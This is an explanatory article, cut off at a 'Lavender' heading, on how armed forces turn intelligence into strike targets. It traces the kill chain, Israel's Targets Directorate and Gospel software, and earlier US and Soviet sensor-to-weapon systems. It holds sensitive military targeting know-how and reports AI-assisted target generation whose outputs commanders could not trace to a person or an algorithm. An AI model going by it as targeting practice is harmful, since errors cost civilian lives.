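# The "intelligence factory" and the "fire factory": how armed forces link target generation to weapons

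## How a strike is made

An air or missile strike follows a long period of desk work. Before a pilot releases a bomb, other people have noticed something on the ground, worked out what it is, decided that they may attack it, chosen a weapon and scheduled the flight. Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the whole sequence, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

A newer description of the same work divides it into two production lines, the first feeding the second. The *intelligence factory* is the people, data and software that turn collected information into targets ready for approval. The *fire factory* is the people and software that assign weapons to approved targets and schedule the attacks. Both phrases come from Israel, which is also the best-documented case, though American, European, Russian and Chinese forces work on the same problem. Software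 now does part of the work on both lines, and the armed forces that use it tend to advertise its speed. It is harder to say whether a faster chain is also a better one, which depends a good deal on the information and targets passed along it.

### One rocket store, six steps

Suppose an armed group keeps forty rockets in the back of a tyre workshop on the edge of a town. The workshop is invented, and real forces split up the jobs in different ways, but the order of work is fairly standard: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. (Military writing shortens this to F2T2EA.)

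Finding a target starts with a hint. A drone films a lorry stopping at the workshop on three nights in a row, and somebody on an intercepted phone call mentions a delivery. An intelligence analyst connects the two and opens a file. At this point the file holds little more than a rough location, a list of sources and a reason for suspicion.

An imagery specialist works out the target's exact coordinates and marks which part of the building the lorry backs up to. A second analyst looks for innocent explanations, such as a delivery of tyres to a tyre workshop. The file then goes forward with a precise position, a description of the building and some statement of how sure the analysts are.

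Tracking sounds odd for a building. But the contents can move even if the walls can't, and so can the people. Somebody has to keep checking that the rockets are still there, and that somebody may also notice that a family lives upstairs. The product is a log, and the most important thing in it is the time of the last confirmation. (If the rockets were on the back of a truck, that time would have to be minutes old.)

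The fourth step is called "target", used here as a verb, and covers the decision to attack and the choice of means. Analysts finish the case for the strike, a legal adviser may review it, specialists estimate what a given bomb would do to the building and the flat above it, and a commander approves or refuses. If the commander approves, strike planners pick the weapon, the aircraft and the hour. This step produces an approved target file, and then an attack order with an aim point, a weapon and a time.

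Engaging is the stage that outsiders see. The aircrew or drone operators take a last look at the target, release the weapon or call off the attack, and report what they dropped and when. Analysts then assess the result by comparing pictures from before and after, listening for the group's reaction and writing a battle damage assessment, which is a judgement of what the weapon hit and whether to strike again. If half the roof has come down but the lorry turns up again the next night, the analysts reopen the file.

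The six steps also help describe automation, because software can do one of them and leave the next to a person. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which recommends describing a system's functions instead of labelling the whole machine "autonomous", splits even "find" into gathering the data, assessing them, and flagging an object or a person as hostile. The paper treats software that follows a target a person has already identified as much less fraught than software that finds the target and hands it to a person to follow. That seems right in the case of the workshop, because a program that picks it out of ten thousand buildings supplies the reason for attacking it, while a camera that keeps itself pointed at the lorry does a tedious job for an operator.

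### Targets, planned and unplanned

A military target is an object, a place or a person that a force considers attacking because of its part in the enemy's fighting. For objects, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The tyre workshop meets this test because of how the group uses it, and stops meeting it once the group has moved the rockets elsewhere for good.

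Armed forces prepare many targets long before they need them and keep them in a target bank, a stored list in which each entry has a location, a justification and the data for an attack. These entries go out of date. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli intelligence checks again shortly before a strike that the military object is still in place and that no new civilians have come into the line of fire. The newspaper gives the example of the head of Hamas's cyber operations. Israeli intelligence collected information on him in peacetime and verified it again close to 12 May 2021, during that month's fighting in Gaza. Rechecking becomes a bigger task as a bank grows, and the same article reports that Israel's bank for Lebanon grew from hundreds of targets to thousands.

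Deliberate targeting means striking targets that planners prepared in advance, from the target bank or a plan built on it, while dynamic targeting means striking targets found during operations. Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* describes both in the 2026 war with Iran. Planners had chosen targets in advance, and during the fighting the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) struck dozens more that nobody had defined as objectives beforehand. They could do this because Israel controlled the air over Tehran, so intelligence-gathering aircraft could stay overhead alongside the strike aircraft and keep supplying new targets.

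Dynamic targeting can be very quick. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* recounts an incident from the Gaza war that began in October 2023, in which an Intelligence Corps sensor picked up a Hamas squad about to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops. The targeting process that followed took six minutes. The steps that took the workshop days or weeks must all fit into an interval like that, or somebody has to skip some of them. A squad aiming a missile at soldiers is at least easy to identify, but it is unclear what a man is doing when he walks out of a building with a long object under his arm.

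### Two lines and a handover

The two-factory model divides these steps between two factories, partway through step four. The intelligence factory finds, fixes and tracks targets and makes the case for attacking them. It uses imagery, intercepts, informants' reports and old files to produce targets ready for approval. Once a commander approves a target, the fire factory adds information about which aircraft can fly, what munitions are in stock and what else is on the list that day, and produces a schedule of attacks for crews to carry out.

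Published accounts of the Israeli arrangement fit this outline. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, describes target generation as a series of programs that collect and classify intelligence data, ending with a system named the Gospel. The output can go to forces on land, in the air and at sea. In The Japan Times's account of the planning software (2023), an IDF official says that human operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the plans for the raids.

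Those are separate approvals. The first covers whether the force may and should attack the workshop at all. The second covers whether dropping this bomb from this aircraft at two in the afternoon is a sensible way to do it. The plan can be bad even if the target is a good one. The person who checks the plan works mostly from the file, not from the drone footage and phone calls behind it, and has no obvious way of finding out about the family upstairs if the analysts left them out.

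The last step is battle damage assessment. The people best placed to judge a strike are usually those who were watching the target beforehand, so the result goes back to the intelligence factory, which uses it as new intelligence. In the BESA Center's *Israel's Intelligence "Factory"* (2018), Gabi Siboni, a retired Israeli colonel, counts this assessment among the things that make precise strikes possible, along with judging how likely it is that the enemy is inside the building and comparing ways of hitting it. A force that skips assessment will bomb some empty buildings twice and leave some rocket stores standing, and its count of targets struck will not show either error.

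### Where the words come from

The phrase "intelligence factory" comes from Herzl Halevi, the outgoing head of Israeli military intelligence, who said that integration with the air force had "created an intelligence factory for the State of Israel". The defence writer Yaakov Lappin quoted him in an article published by the news agency JNS in April 2018. The BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, reissued the article a few days later. The center's *New Military Intelligence Chief Arrives at Critical Juncture* (2018) records that Halevi had just finished three and a half years in the post.

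Halevi's factory already includes the air force, whereas the first line in the model stops at a target ready for approval. He praised the factory for accuracy, flexibility, reliability and staying up to date, but did not mention the number of targets. Lappin took him to mean the "War Between the Wars", a mostly secret campaign of selective strikes on emerging threats, in which a few very good targets are worth more than a long list. The Algemeiner's *New Israeli Military Intelligence Chief Arrives at Critical Juncture* (2018) reports that Halevi also credited a third partner, the corps that runs the IDF's computing and communications networks. Without it, the other two would have had trouble sharing information.

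"Fire Factory" is the name of a piece of software. Bloomberg reported on it on 16 July 2023, in a story that also ran as Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023). The story described one system that recommended targets for air strikes and another, Fire Factory, that planned the raids on targets the military had already approved. Only the second has "factory" in its name. The IDF has also used the word for other things. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals its artificial intelligence war data 'factory'* is about processing data with algorithms and sending it to troops at the front.

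The pairing of an "intelligence factory" with a "fire factory" is a description, and it would be a mistake to treat it as established Israeli doctrine. A Hebrew military text that joins the two terms may exist, but *Going on the Attack* (The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2022), which explains the theory behind the IDF's multi-year plan, uses neither term. Brigadier General Eran Ortal wrote it while he was head of the Dado Center, the IDF's institute for military thought. He described much the same idea as an "intelligence/air force attack system" that, with better data processing, would be able to attack more targets, faster and more accurately.

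### What the comparison catches, and what it misses

The factory language does reflect the volume of work. Levitt's *Israeli Air Force Re-Organization Aims for Expanded Capacity* describes an air force programme that followed the eight-day Gaza operation of November 2012, in which Israel struck 1,500 targets. The programme aimed to make the air force able to identify and attack ten times as many. Reaching 15,000 requires divided labour and a standard product, because a few gifted officers could not study that many cases from scratch. Each entry has the same fields in the same order, so a planner who has never heard of the tyre workshop can use its file, and a computer can sort it among thousands of others.

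It also directs attention to bottlenecks. For years Israel's was target generation. Ephraim Segoli, a former air base commander, told Lappin of a recurring gap between what the air force could strike and the supply of suitable targets. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that in earlier conflicts the air force would run out of targets after a few weeks. Israel announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to produce more. By late 2022 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, was claiming, in JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'*, that AI let military intelligence generate as many targets in a month as it once had in a year.

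How a twelvefold increase affects the whole chain depends on the other stations. In a hypothetical chain, analysts produce 100 files a day, commanders can properly review 60, and the air force can strike 40. Throughput, the number of targets that pass through the whole chain in a given time, is 40 a day. Doubling the analysts' output doesn't raise throughput, but the backlog awaiting review grows by 140 files a day instead of 40. If the air force doubles its capacity instead, throughput rises only to 60, because review is now the slowest station. The easiest way to speed up the chain is then to review less carefully.

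Even the target counts are less solid than the factory comparison suggests, because published figures may not distinguish targets identified from targets struck. During the first weeks of the Gaza war, The Times of Israel reported the IDF's statement that it had struck more than 12,000 targets. Ynetnews gave "over 12,000" as the number of targets that military intelligence had identified. These could be two counts that happened to coincide, or one count described in two ways.

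The larger problem is the idea of a standard product. Gershon HaCohen, a retired Israeli major general, argues in the Dado Center's *"Swords of Iron" War, Vol. B* (2025) that each war is a one-off event, whereas engineering deals with patterns that repeat identically, and that war has no universal measure of success. He is writing about whole wars, but the point also applies to single targets, perhaps more strongly. Two rocket stores can have identical entries on the target form and still require opposite decisions because one of them is under a clinic. Factories handle variation by accepting a defect rate and checking samples. An officer who approves strikes can't use that method as easily, because one wrong file can kill people even if the other ninety-nine are correct.

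The factory comparison also leaves out the enemy's efforts to avoid being found. Kochavi wrote in his foreword to the Dado Center's *The Road to Military Transformation* (2019) that the enemy learns and changes all the time. According to Ortal, Israel's opponents watched Western air power in the 1990s and turned to concealment, light infantry that is hard to spot, and long-range rockets, until they showed themselves unmistakably only when they fired. If a target-generation system learns to look for tyre workshops with lorries outside, the enemy will eventually stop using them, and the system will mostly find ordinary tyre workshops. The enemy's reactions can also help the attacker. A senior intelligence officer told The Times of Israel that in war the enemy "behaves differently and creates new opportunities", and the IDF counted some 1,200 new targets in the first days of its ground offensive.

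Armed forces can only target what someone has noticed. In Ynetnews' *How IDF experts planned the conquest of the Gaza Strip*, an officer identified only as Lieutenant Colonel R. recalled planned operations over the years that tried to hit a single lathe for making munitions. When ground troops later reached the area, they found an entire munitions factory that the strikes had missed.

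## How the idea entered military planning

In the 1960s, the US Air Force also had trouble finding targets it could not see, which were spread over much of southern Laos. North Vietnam was sending troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads and paths, and the traffic peaked at night. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* explains that Laos was neutral, and that the United States could not send in large numbers of ground troops to stop the lorries. Pilots had to find the lorries and stop them instead.

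By 1966 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, no longer believed that bombing North Vietnam would stop the flow of troops and supplies to the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) says he took up a Harvard law professor's suggestion of a barrier across Vietnam and Laos. A group of university scientists known as the Jasons studied the idea that summer and proposed using mines and battery-powered sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a barrier would need six or seven army divisions and take up to four years, and the senior commanders in the Pacific also opposed it, but McNamara went ahead. The fortified line in Vietnam achieved little, but the Air Force built the part in Laos, which became known as Igloo White.

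### The sensor barrier in Laos

Igloo White linked sensors, relay aircraft and a computing centre. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along the roads. Some were microphones that hung from the trees by their parachutes, and others stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations. Their signals were too weak to reach the centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to pass them on.

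Gatlin (1968), an Air Force colonel, watched the centre at work that March and described it in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*. Four officers worked at a time, most of them lieutenants, and each received a new printout every five minutes showing which sensors had gone off and for how long. An officer could work out a speed from the distance between two sensors and the time between their activations. If the sensors stood 500 metres apart and the second went off 106 seconds after the first, something was moving at about 17 kilometres an hour. The length of each activation gave a rough count of vehicles. One such calculation produced a report of five lorries heading north.

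Thunder, gunfire and animals also set off the sensors, and some went off for no outside reason, so the officer could report only a suspicion. He sent his report to an airborne command post, which could dispatch a spotter pilot to look for the lorries and then call in an attack. The centre had no control over what happened after that. In good conditions, strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

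Between 1 December 1967 and 24 March 1968 the centre sent out 3,964 reports. Spotters confirmed 446, and 370, or about 9%, led to air attacks. Gatlin breaks down the 1,114 reports that went unconfirmed in January. In 374 cases a pilot looked and saw nothing, and bad weather accounted for 155. But in 328 cases strikes were already in progress in the area, and in 138 no spotter was free. Pilots were finding plenty of lorries by older methods, and a spotter on his way to check a sensor report often came across a convoy first. Aircraft were the scarce resource that winter, and Gatlin judged a system for producing more targets almost redundant on that stretch of the trail.

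The equipment and procedures also caused problems. By 23 March, aircraft had dropped 886 sensors into the main lorry area, of which 177 still worked. The Navy planes that dropped most of the early ones missed their marks by hundreds of metres on average, which made calculations of speed and position inaccurate. Each new string in Laos needed approval from the American embassy in Vientiane, which usually took three or four days, and the drop itself needed 48 hours' notice. Placing new sensors therefore took most of a week, although the system could put a bomber over a convoy in minutes.

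The officers at the tables also wanted to know whether they had been right, but they seldom found out. Gatlin thought that the low rate of confirmation made them less willing to declare targets. In April 1968 the Air Force responded by asking for fewer reports. The centre would look for large concentrations of lorries, spend longer on analysis, and have aircraft waiting on the ground to act on what it found.

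The same technology did better at Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base in South Vietnam. From late January the sensors there generated 2,406 suspected targets. The centre passed nearly all of them directly to the Marines, who fired artillery at the targets when they had the ammunition. Their guns were already in range, and they didn't need a pilot to go and look first. Records of the results were patchy, though the Marines said they were pleased.

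The results in Laos were long disputed. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 lorries in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. These claims covered all its strikes on the trail, whether or not sensors had prompted them. Senate staff pointed out that 20,000 was well above the American embassy's estimate of the number of lorries in the whole of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent, a figure that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary. A later Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, found that the claims roughly matched North Vietnam's lorry imports, so they are possible but not proven.

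North Vietnamese soldiers drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the sensors. They also kept building roads where there were no sensors. In 1972 their tanks travelled the length of the trail undetected and reached South Vietnam.

*The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign, cautions that a system may do brilliantly in tests but fail in combat, or fail on one battlefield but succeed years later on another. The next American attempt did not get past testing.

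### Assault Breaker

In the mid-1970s NATO planners expected to hold the first wave of a Soviet attack in Europe at the front, at least for a while, but they worried about the second wave of massed armoured forces behind it. According to GAO's *Decisions To Be Made in Charting Future of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), the only non-nuclear way to attack those forces was to send piloted aircraft deep over enemy territory.

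In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar expert at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, proposed using radar to steer missiles towards moving vehicles, much as air defence crews steer missiles at aircraft. Radar could already pick out such vehicles at long range. A Pentagon advisory board reported the following year that most of the necessary technology existed or was close, but that nobody had tried to put it together. DARPA began doing so in 1978 under the name Assault Breaker. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) traces the programme from Strom's proposal onward.

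An airborne radar called Pave Mover, flying well behind NATO's lines, would find a column of tanks. A ground centre would combine the radar picture with other intelligence and choose a target. A missile would fly towards the area on its own guidance, receive a correction from the radar on the way, and release small munitions, each of which would search for a tank and attack it. The centre would have to decide quickly because the tanks would keep moving.

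DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, worried that the scheme was "fragile", because it depended on so many separate things working in combat. Suppose there are five links, namely the radar, the control centre, the missile, the mid-course correction and the munitions, and that each works nine times out of ten. If their failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 percent. With links that work eight times out of ten, the figure falls to 33 percent. (These percentages are illustrative. Nobody had real ones, which was a good reason to run a test.)

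The contractors tried the parts separately and then in combination. One type of seeker failed its free-fall trials, and the Pentagon dropped it in 1980. The team ran the final trials of radar, missile and munitions together at the White Sands range in New Mexico in late 1982. Several went wrong, but in the last one, five guided munitions hit five tanks, one each.

The result was impressive, but the tanks were standing still, and a radar on the ground replaced the airborne one. A rival munition, which fired a metal slug at the tank from a distance, scored no hits in the final trials. The White Sands test showed that the munitions could find tanks if a missile brought them to the right place. But a ten-minute delay makes no difference when the tanks are parked, so the test gave little indication of how fast the chain was.

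BETA, a parallel DARPA project, was the part closest to an intelligence factory. It used computers to try to combine reports from radars, intercepted signals and other sensors, looking for several reports that pointed to the same object. Before it began, officials had counted more than fifty studies of this problem but no systematic attempt to build and evaluate a solution. The Army and the Air Force then disagreed about which sensors to include. BETA ran on its own timetable and never joined the main trials, so the 1982 shots did not test the fusion of intelligence.

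No one ever fielded Assault Breaker as a single system. According to Van Atta and colleagues, it would have made Army missiles depend on Air Force radar, and the Air Force would have had to find targets for the Army that it could have attacked itself. The program also competed for money with the M1 tank and the F-16 fighter. The services instead took the parts they wanted. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* lists several later weapons and aircraft among the program's results. DARPA's *JSTARS* says Pave Mover became the basis for the JSTARS radar aircraft, which the Air Force rushed to the Gulf War as a prototype.

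### The reconnaissance-strike complex

Soviet officers were working on the same combination and took Assault Breaker very seriously, arguably more so than the American services did. They used the term *reconnaissance-strike complex* for sensors, a command post and long-range precision weapons designed as one system. The sensors find a target deep behind the front, the command post processes their data, and the weapons attack before the target has moved. They called a shorter-range version built around artillery a *reconnaissance-fire complex*.

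Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in May 1984 that the new weapons could make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. He also thought that nuclear weapons were becoming less useful militarily, because neither side could use them without ruin. If conventional missiles could do some of the same jobs at similar ranges, a general staff could plan for a large war fought without nuclear weapons. Ogarkov lost his post that September and repeated the argument in a book published the following April.

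His tenfold increase was a forecast that had not been tested in war. The Soviet Union never fielded the complete system on the scale its theorists had described. The country was weak in microelectronics, which the sensors and command posts needed most, and it dissolved in 1991.

According to a study that the US Department of Defense later released, the Soviet military was perhaps the first to argue that a new revolution in warfare was under way, and Russian officers came to believe that superiority in this kind of war comes from superior reconnaissance, target acquisition and command systems. On that view, an army should invest in good reconnaissance before it buys excellent missiles.

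### Seventy-two hours

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition ran its air campaign from a single daily document, the air tasking order, which listed what each unit would fly, when, and against which target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support* points out that "order" is slightly misleading, because the staff under General Charles Horner, the American air commander, asked each national force what it could contribute before writing it. The shared schedule coordinated several air forces and made them less likely to shoot at each other.

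The usual figure for the cycle is 72 hours. Planners spent roughly the first 48 choosing targets, assigning aircraft and weapons, and writing and sending out the order, and crews flew the missions over the remaining 24. At any time, the staff was overseeing one day's attacks, preparing the next day's order and outlining the one after that. The order was too long for the Navy's aircraft carriers to receive over their communications links, so aircraft flew copies out to them.

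This worked well enough for bridges and bunkers, which don't move, but it was far too slow for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, whose crews could fire and drive off in minutes. The coalition kept aircraft over the likely launch areas to remove the two-day wait, but aircrews still had to find a launcher in the desert at night, among decoys and ordinary lorries. After the war, investigators found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

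The US Air Force spent the following decade trying to close the gap between the two speeds. In 1996 its chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the early twenty-first century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. Under John Jumper, who became chief of staff in 2001, the service aimed to strike fleeting targets within "single-digit minutes" of detection. To do this, it put missiles on the Predator drone, which until then had carried only cameras, so that the crew watching a target could attack it without handing it over. It also kept bombers in the air without assigned targets and sent them coordinates when a target appeared.

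The second method was tried in a widely reported strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003, after American officials received a tip that Saddam Hussein was in a building in the Mansour district. A B-1 bomber already in flight dropped four bombs on the building about twelve minutes after its crew received the coordinates. Saddam survived, and the bombs killed civilians in the neighbourhood. The twelve minutes covered only the last part of the chain, and the strike failed because of an earlier part, the tip.

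### The bank runs out

American planners were mainly trying to hit targets that moved. Israel had a more basic problem in 2006, when its air force had too few targets of any kind.

Israel already had one working model of how to find targets. In the 1973 war, Soviet-made missiles shot down many Israeli aircraft. The air force responded by systematically collecting and combining data on enemy missile batteries, which helped it decisively defeat Syria's air defences in 1982. This account comes from the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which is relaying The Economist. Missile batteries suit this method because they are limited in number, have a recognisable layout and emit radar signals when they operate.

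Hezbollah's rockets in southern Lebanon were much harder to catalogue. As the 34-day war of 2006 dragged on, Israeli generals complained, by the same account, that "the bank has run out of targets." Israel had used up its catalogued targets, but Hezbollah still had rockets and kept firing them until the ceasefire.

The evidence for the story is credible but limited. Hvylya attributes the complaint to unnamed generals and gives neither a date in the war nor a number of targets. Israel's official inquiry, the Winograd Commission, concluded in 2008 that rocket fire on civilians had lasted throughout the war and that the army had not responded to it effectively. A shortage of good targets could explain this, but so could a full list of the wrong ones, or rockets that were hard to destroy. RUSI and the former air base commander Ephraim Segoli both describe such shortages as a recurring problem,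 so this one was probably real, but its size and when it began to matter are much less clear.

Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, extended the methods the air force had developed for missile batteries to every kind of target. An analyst knows roughly what a missile battery looks like, but a rocket store may look like any other house on the street. To identify one, the analyst has to rely on who visits, what they say on the telephone and what an informant reports, each of which can mislead in a way that a radar signal usually doesn't.

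### From Gaza to the Targets Directorate

Israel used its larger target banks in Gaza. At the start of its December 2008 operation, its aircraft reportedly struck about a hundred preselected targets in under four minutes. Eventually, according to Hvylya, the chief of staff kept a bound list of Hamas targets at hand and could pick one within minutes of a rocket launch.

The Israeli chief of staff could answer a rocket within minutes because analysts had done most of the work months earlier, whereas the Americans wanted to complete the whole process, from detection to attack, in single-digit minutes. The interval between the rocket and the Israeli reply therefore does not show how long ago anyone last checked the target. Working from a stored list also makes the choice of target partly independent of the event that prompts the attack, since the listed building may have nothing to do with the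 crew that fired the rocket.

Short exchanges of fire used up few entries, but longer operations used many. The operation of November 2012 used almost 190 targets a day. A UN inquiry counted more than 6,000 Israeli air strikes in the 51-day war of 2014, or about 120 a day. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is for targets and the second for strikes, and the 2014 war had several ceasefires. Still, they show no sign of the tenfold increase that the air force had planned after 2012.

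Aviv Kochavi became chief of staff in January 2019 and made the supply of targets one of his priorities. This priority fitted Momentum, his wider plan for the army, which relied on finding and destroying enemy forces quickly. He ordered the creation of the General Staff Targets Directorate (sometimes translated as "Targeting Directorate"). Israel National News reported on the opening of the directorate's targeting centre, relying largely on the army's account.

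The directorate was to bring together all the IDF units that acquired targets, both for emergencies and for routine operations. It was also to work more closely with the regional commands and service branches that would use the targets, and to speed up target acquisition on every front, in order of importance. On Kochavi's orders, the directorate focused on Gaza, the southern front, in its first weeks.

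The new directorate's place in the hierarchy was slightly awkward. By name it came under the General Staff, above the individual services, which made sense because it had to serve all of them. But the targeting centre belonged to the Military Intelligence Directorate and was at the Gelilot base. A colonel commanded the new directorate, and the head of military intelligence, Major General Tamir Hayman, opened the centre. In practice, the chief of staff set the priorities and military intelligence supplied much of the means to meet them, including its work in data science and machine learning, which the army said it was combining for target acquisition for the first time. According to RUSI, the new directorate consisted of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, who drew on drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and records of how people and groups moved.

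Bringing these people together addressed the problem of divided evidence. If the air force, a regional command and an intelligence unit each hold a third of the evidence about a building, none of them may have enough to propose it as a target. Together they might have a strong case, or find that there isn't one. Hayman said at the opening that "along with the quantity" his people must not disappoint in quality. Only quantity had an obvious measure, the rate of acquisition.

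### Why weapons stopped being the limit

In Laos in early 1968, the Americans could see more lorries than they had aircraft to attack. In 2006, Israel had aircraft ready but was running out of targets. The main reason for the difference is that weapons had become accurate, so an air force could strike more targets.

A hypothetical air force that flies 200 attack missions a day might need ten missions to destroy one building with unguided bombs, so its planners need 20 targets a day. If each mission instead carries two guided bombs, each able to destroy a building, they need 400. A bank of 4,000 targets would last more than six months at the first rate but ten days at the second, and adding aircraft would empty it sooner.

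The American cases led to a similar conclusion in a different way. By 2003 a bomber could be over Baghdad with its weapons ready before anyone knew what it would attack, so most of the delay and error came from the information. Mobile targets make this harder because planners can't keep them in a target bank for long.

Weapons still matter. The Marines at Khe Sanh held their fire when they ran low on shells, and a long war can use up munitions as well as targets. But a force with plenty of guided bombs will tend to try to improve its intelligence analysis next. In terms of the invented air force, Kochavi's directorate was an attempt to get 400 files a day from a system that had developed to produce 20.

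## How targets are produced

To go from 20 files a day to 400, an intelligence service needs a different way of making them, and collecting more raw material may not help. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, already intercepted more than its analysts could read, and its early software was of limited use. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation also published by the NZ Herald, gives this example. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of whom would not give their names.

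### From raw data to a file

Target production starts with data collection. Sensors on drones, on F-35 aircraft and under the ground supply billions of signals, and Unit 8200 adds calls and messages. Software then sorts this material and converts it into common formats. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* considers this impossible to do by hand at this scale. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, built a shared database called "the pool" to hold all military intelligence.

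Next, an analyst or a program joins records about the same person or place. For the tyre workshop, one record might hold a phone number, another a lorry's number plate and a third a photograph of the yard. These records are of little use until the analyst or program establishes that the phone belongs to the driver and that his lorry is the one in the photograph. Mistakes are easy to make, because the records of two men with the same name can be combined into a single suspect who seems more active than either man was.

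Software then looks for patterns in the joined records. Some programs produce a score, such as the likelihood that a person belongs to an armed group, and others compare images. The NZ Herald describes an algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. The tools speed up the search, but somebody still has to decide whether the fabric is covering a rocket or something harmless.

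Under the older review procedure, analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target before it entered the target bank. The value of the second source depends largely on its independence. If each source is wrong one time in five and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in 25. But if the second source is a score that a program calculated from the first, both may be wrong nearly as often as the first source alone. Analysts can more easily mistake related sources for independent ones when programs share a pool of data, because several programs can draw on the same intercept.

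The finished file gives precise coordinates, down to a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation that drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, reports that the file also includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike is likely to kill. An individual analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but according to Dwoskin's sources, the reports for senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. One former senior official wasn't sure that the people who prepared the reports knew either.

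### Sites, people and moving objects

Target production can result in a file on a building, a file on a named person, or an alert that a sensor has detected something moving. These depend on different evidence and go out of date at different rates, but discussions of "AI targeting" often fail to distinguish them.

The evidence for a site is largely physical, such as fresh digging, a new ventilation shaft, or lorries that arrive at odd hours. The Jerusalem Post, which visited the Israeli target bank in 2023, reports that its fixed targets are usually command centres, lookout posts, and places where Hamas or Hezbollah make or store weapons. Such a site stays in the same place for years, and its use may stay the same for months.

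A file on a person contains two claims, that he belongs to an armed group and that he is in a particular place. The claim about his location can be out of date within minutes, even if he stays in the group for years. Forces often use a phone to locate him. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) argues that phone location is not accurate enough to show that a given person is in a given place, partly because people in a war change phones and numbers, and networks fail. An Israeli reservist also told the London Review of Books that people connected to Hamas's military wing had thrown away their phones and gone underground. The people who are easiest to locate by phone may therefore be those with less reason to hide.

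An analyst can identify a moving target, such as a rocket launcher on a truck, without knowing anyone's name. The evidence is the object's appearance and behavior, and it stays valid for about as long as the sensor can keep the object in view. The anti-tank squad that Israeli forces struck within six minutes was a target of this kind. A missile launcher's distinctive shape makes it easier to identify than a car, which could belong to anyone.

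Family homes cause the most confusion because the file on a home lists a fixed address and coordinates, like the file on a site, but the reason for the attack is a person. The coordinates can be correct while he is elsewhere. A separate tool, reportedly named Where's Daddy?, alerts operators when the phone of someone on the target list enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but not how the tool works.

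### Gospel

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) deals with sites. According to the IDF (2024), the army first used it operationally in Gaza in 2021. It combines data from separate databases and suggests physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. An analyst must then examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. The IDF denies that Gospel selects targets on its own or that its suggestion can be the only basis for a target.

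The unnamed sources described a more productive system to +972 Magazine. They said Gospel automatically recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived, and handled more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could have. The magazine's investigation divides the targets that Israeli aircraft struck in Gaza into ordinary military targets, tunnels, operatives' homes, and "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Dwoskin's sources describe Gospel as an umbrella system on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms, which analysts could query like a database.

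The two accounts agree more about what the software produces than about what people then do with it. In November 2023 the IDF was advertising automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace". In a longer version of that statement, in Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the IDF explained that the system gives a researcher a recommendation, and that the goal is "a complete match" between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification. By June 2024, after months of criticism, the IDF was stressing that its tools do not "generate targets on their own". The statements can be reconciled, but the emphasis had noticeably changed.

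The goal of a complete match between the software and the analysts is also ambiguous. Analysts may agree with the software every time because it is excellent or because they hardly check its suggestions. The share of suggestions they reject, and their reasons, would help show which is true, but the IDF's account includes neither.

Besides Gospel and Lavender, Dwoskin lists Flow, which lets soldiers query several datasets; Hunter, an app that gives troops in the field direct access to information; and two other algorithmic programs, Alchemist and Depth of Wisdom. Being on this list is weak evidence that a program chooses targets.

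### Lavender

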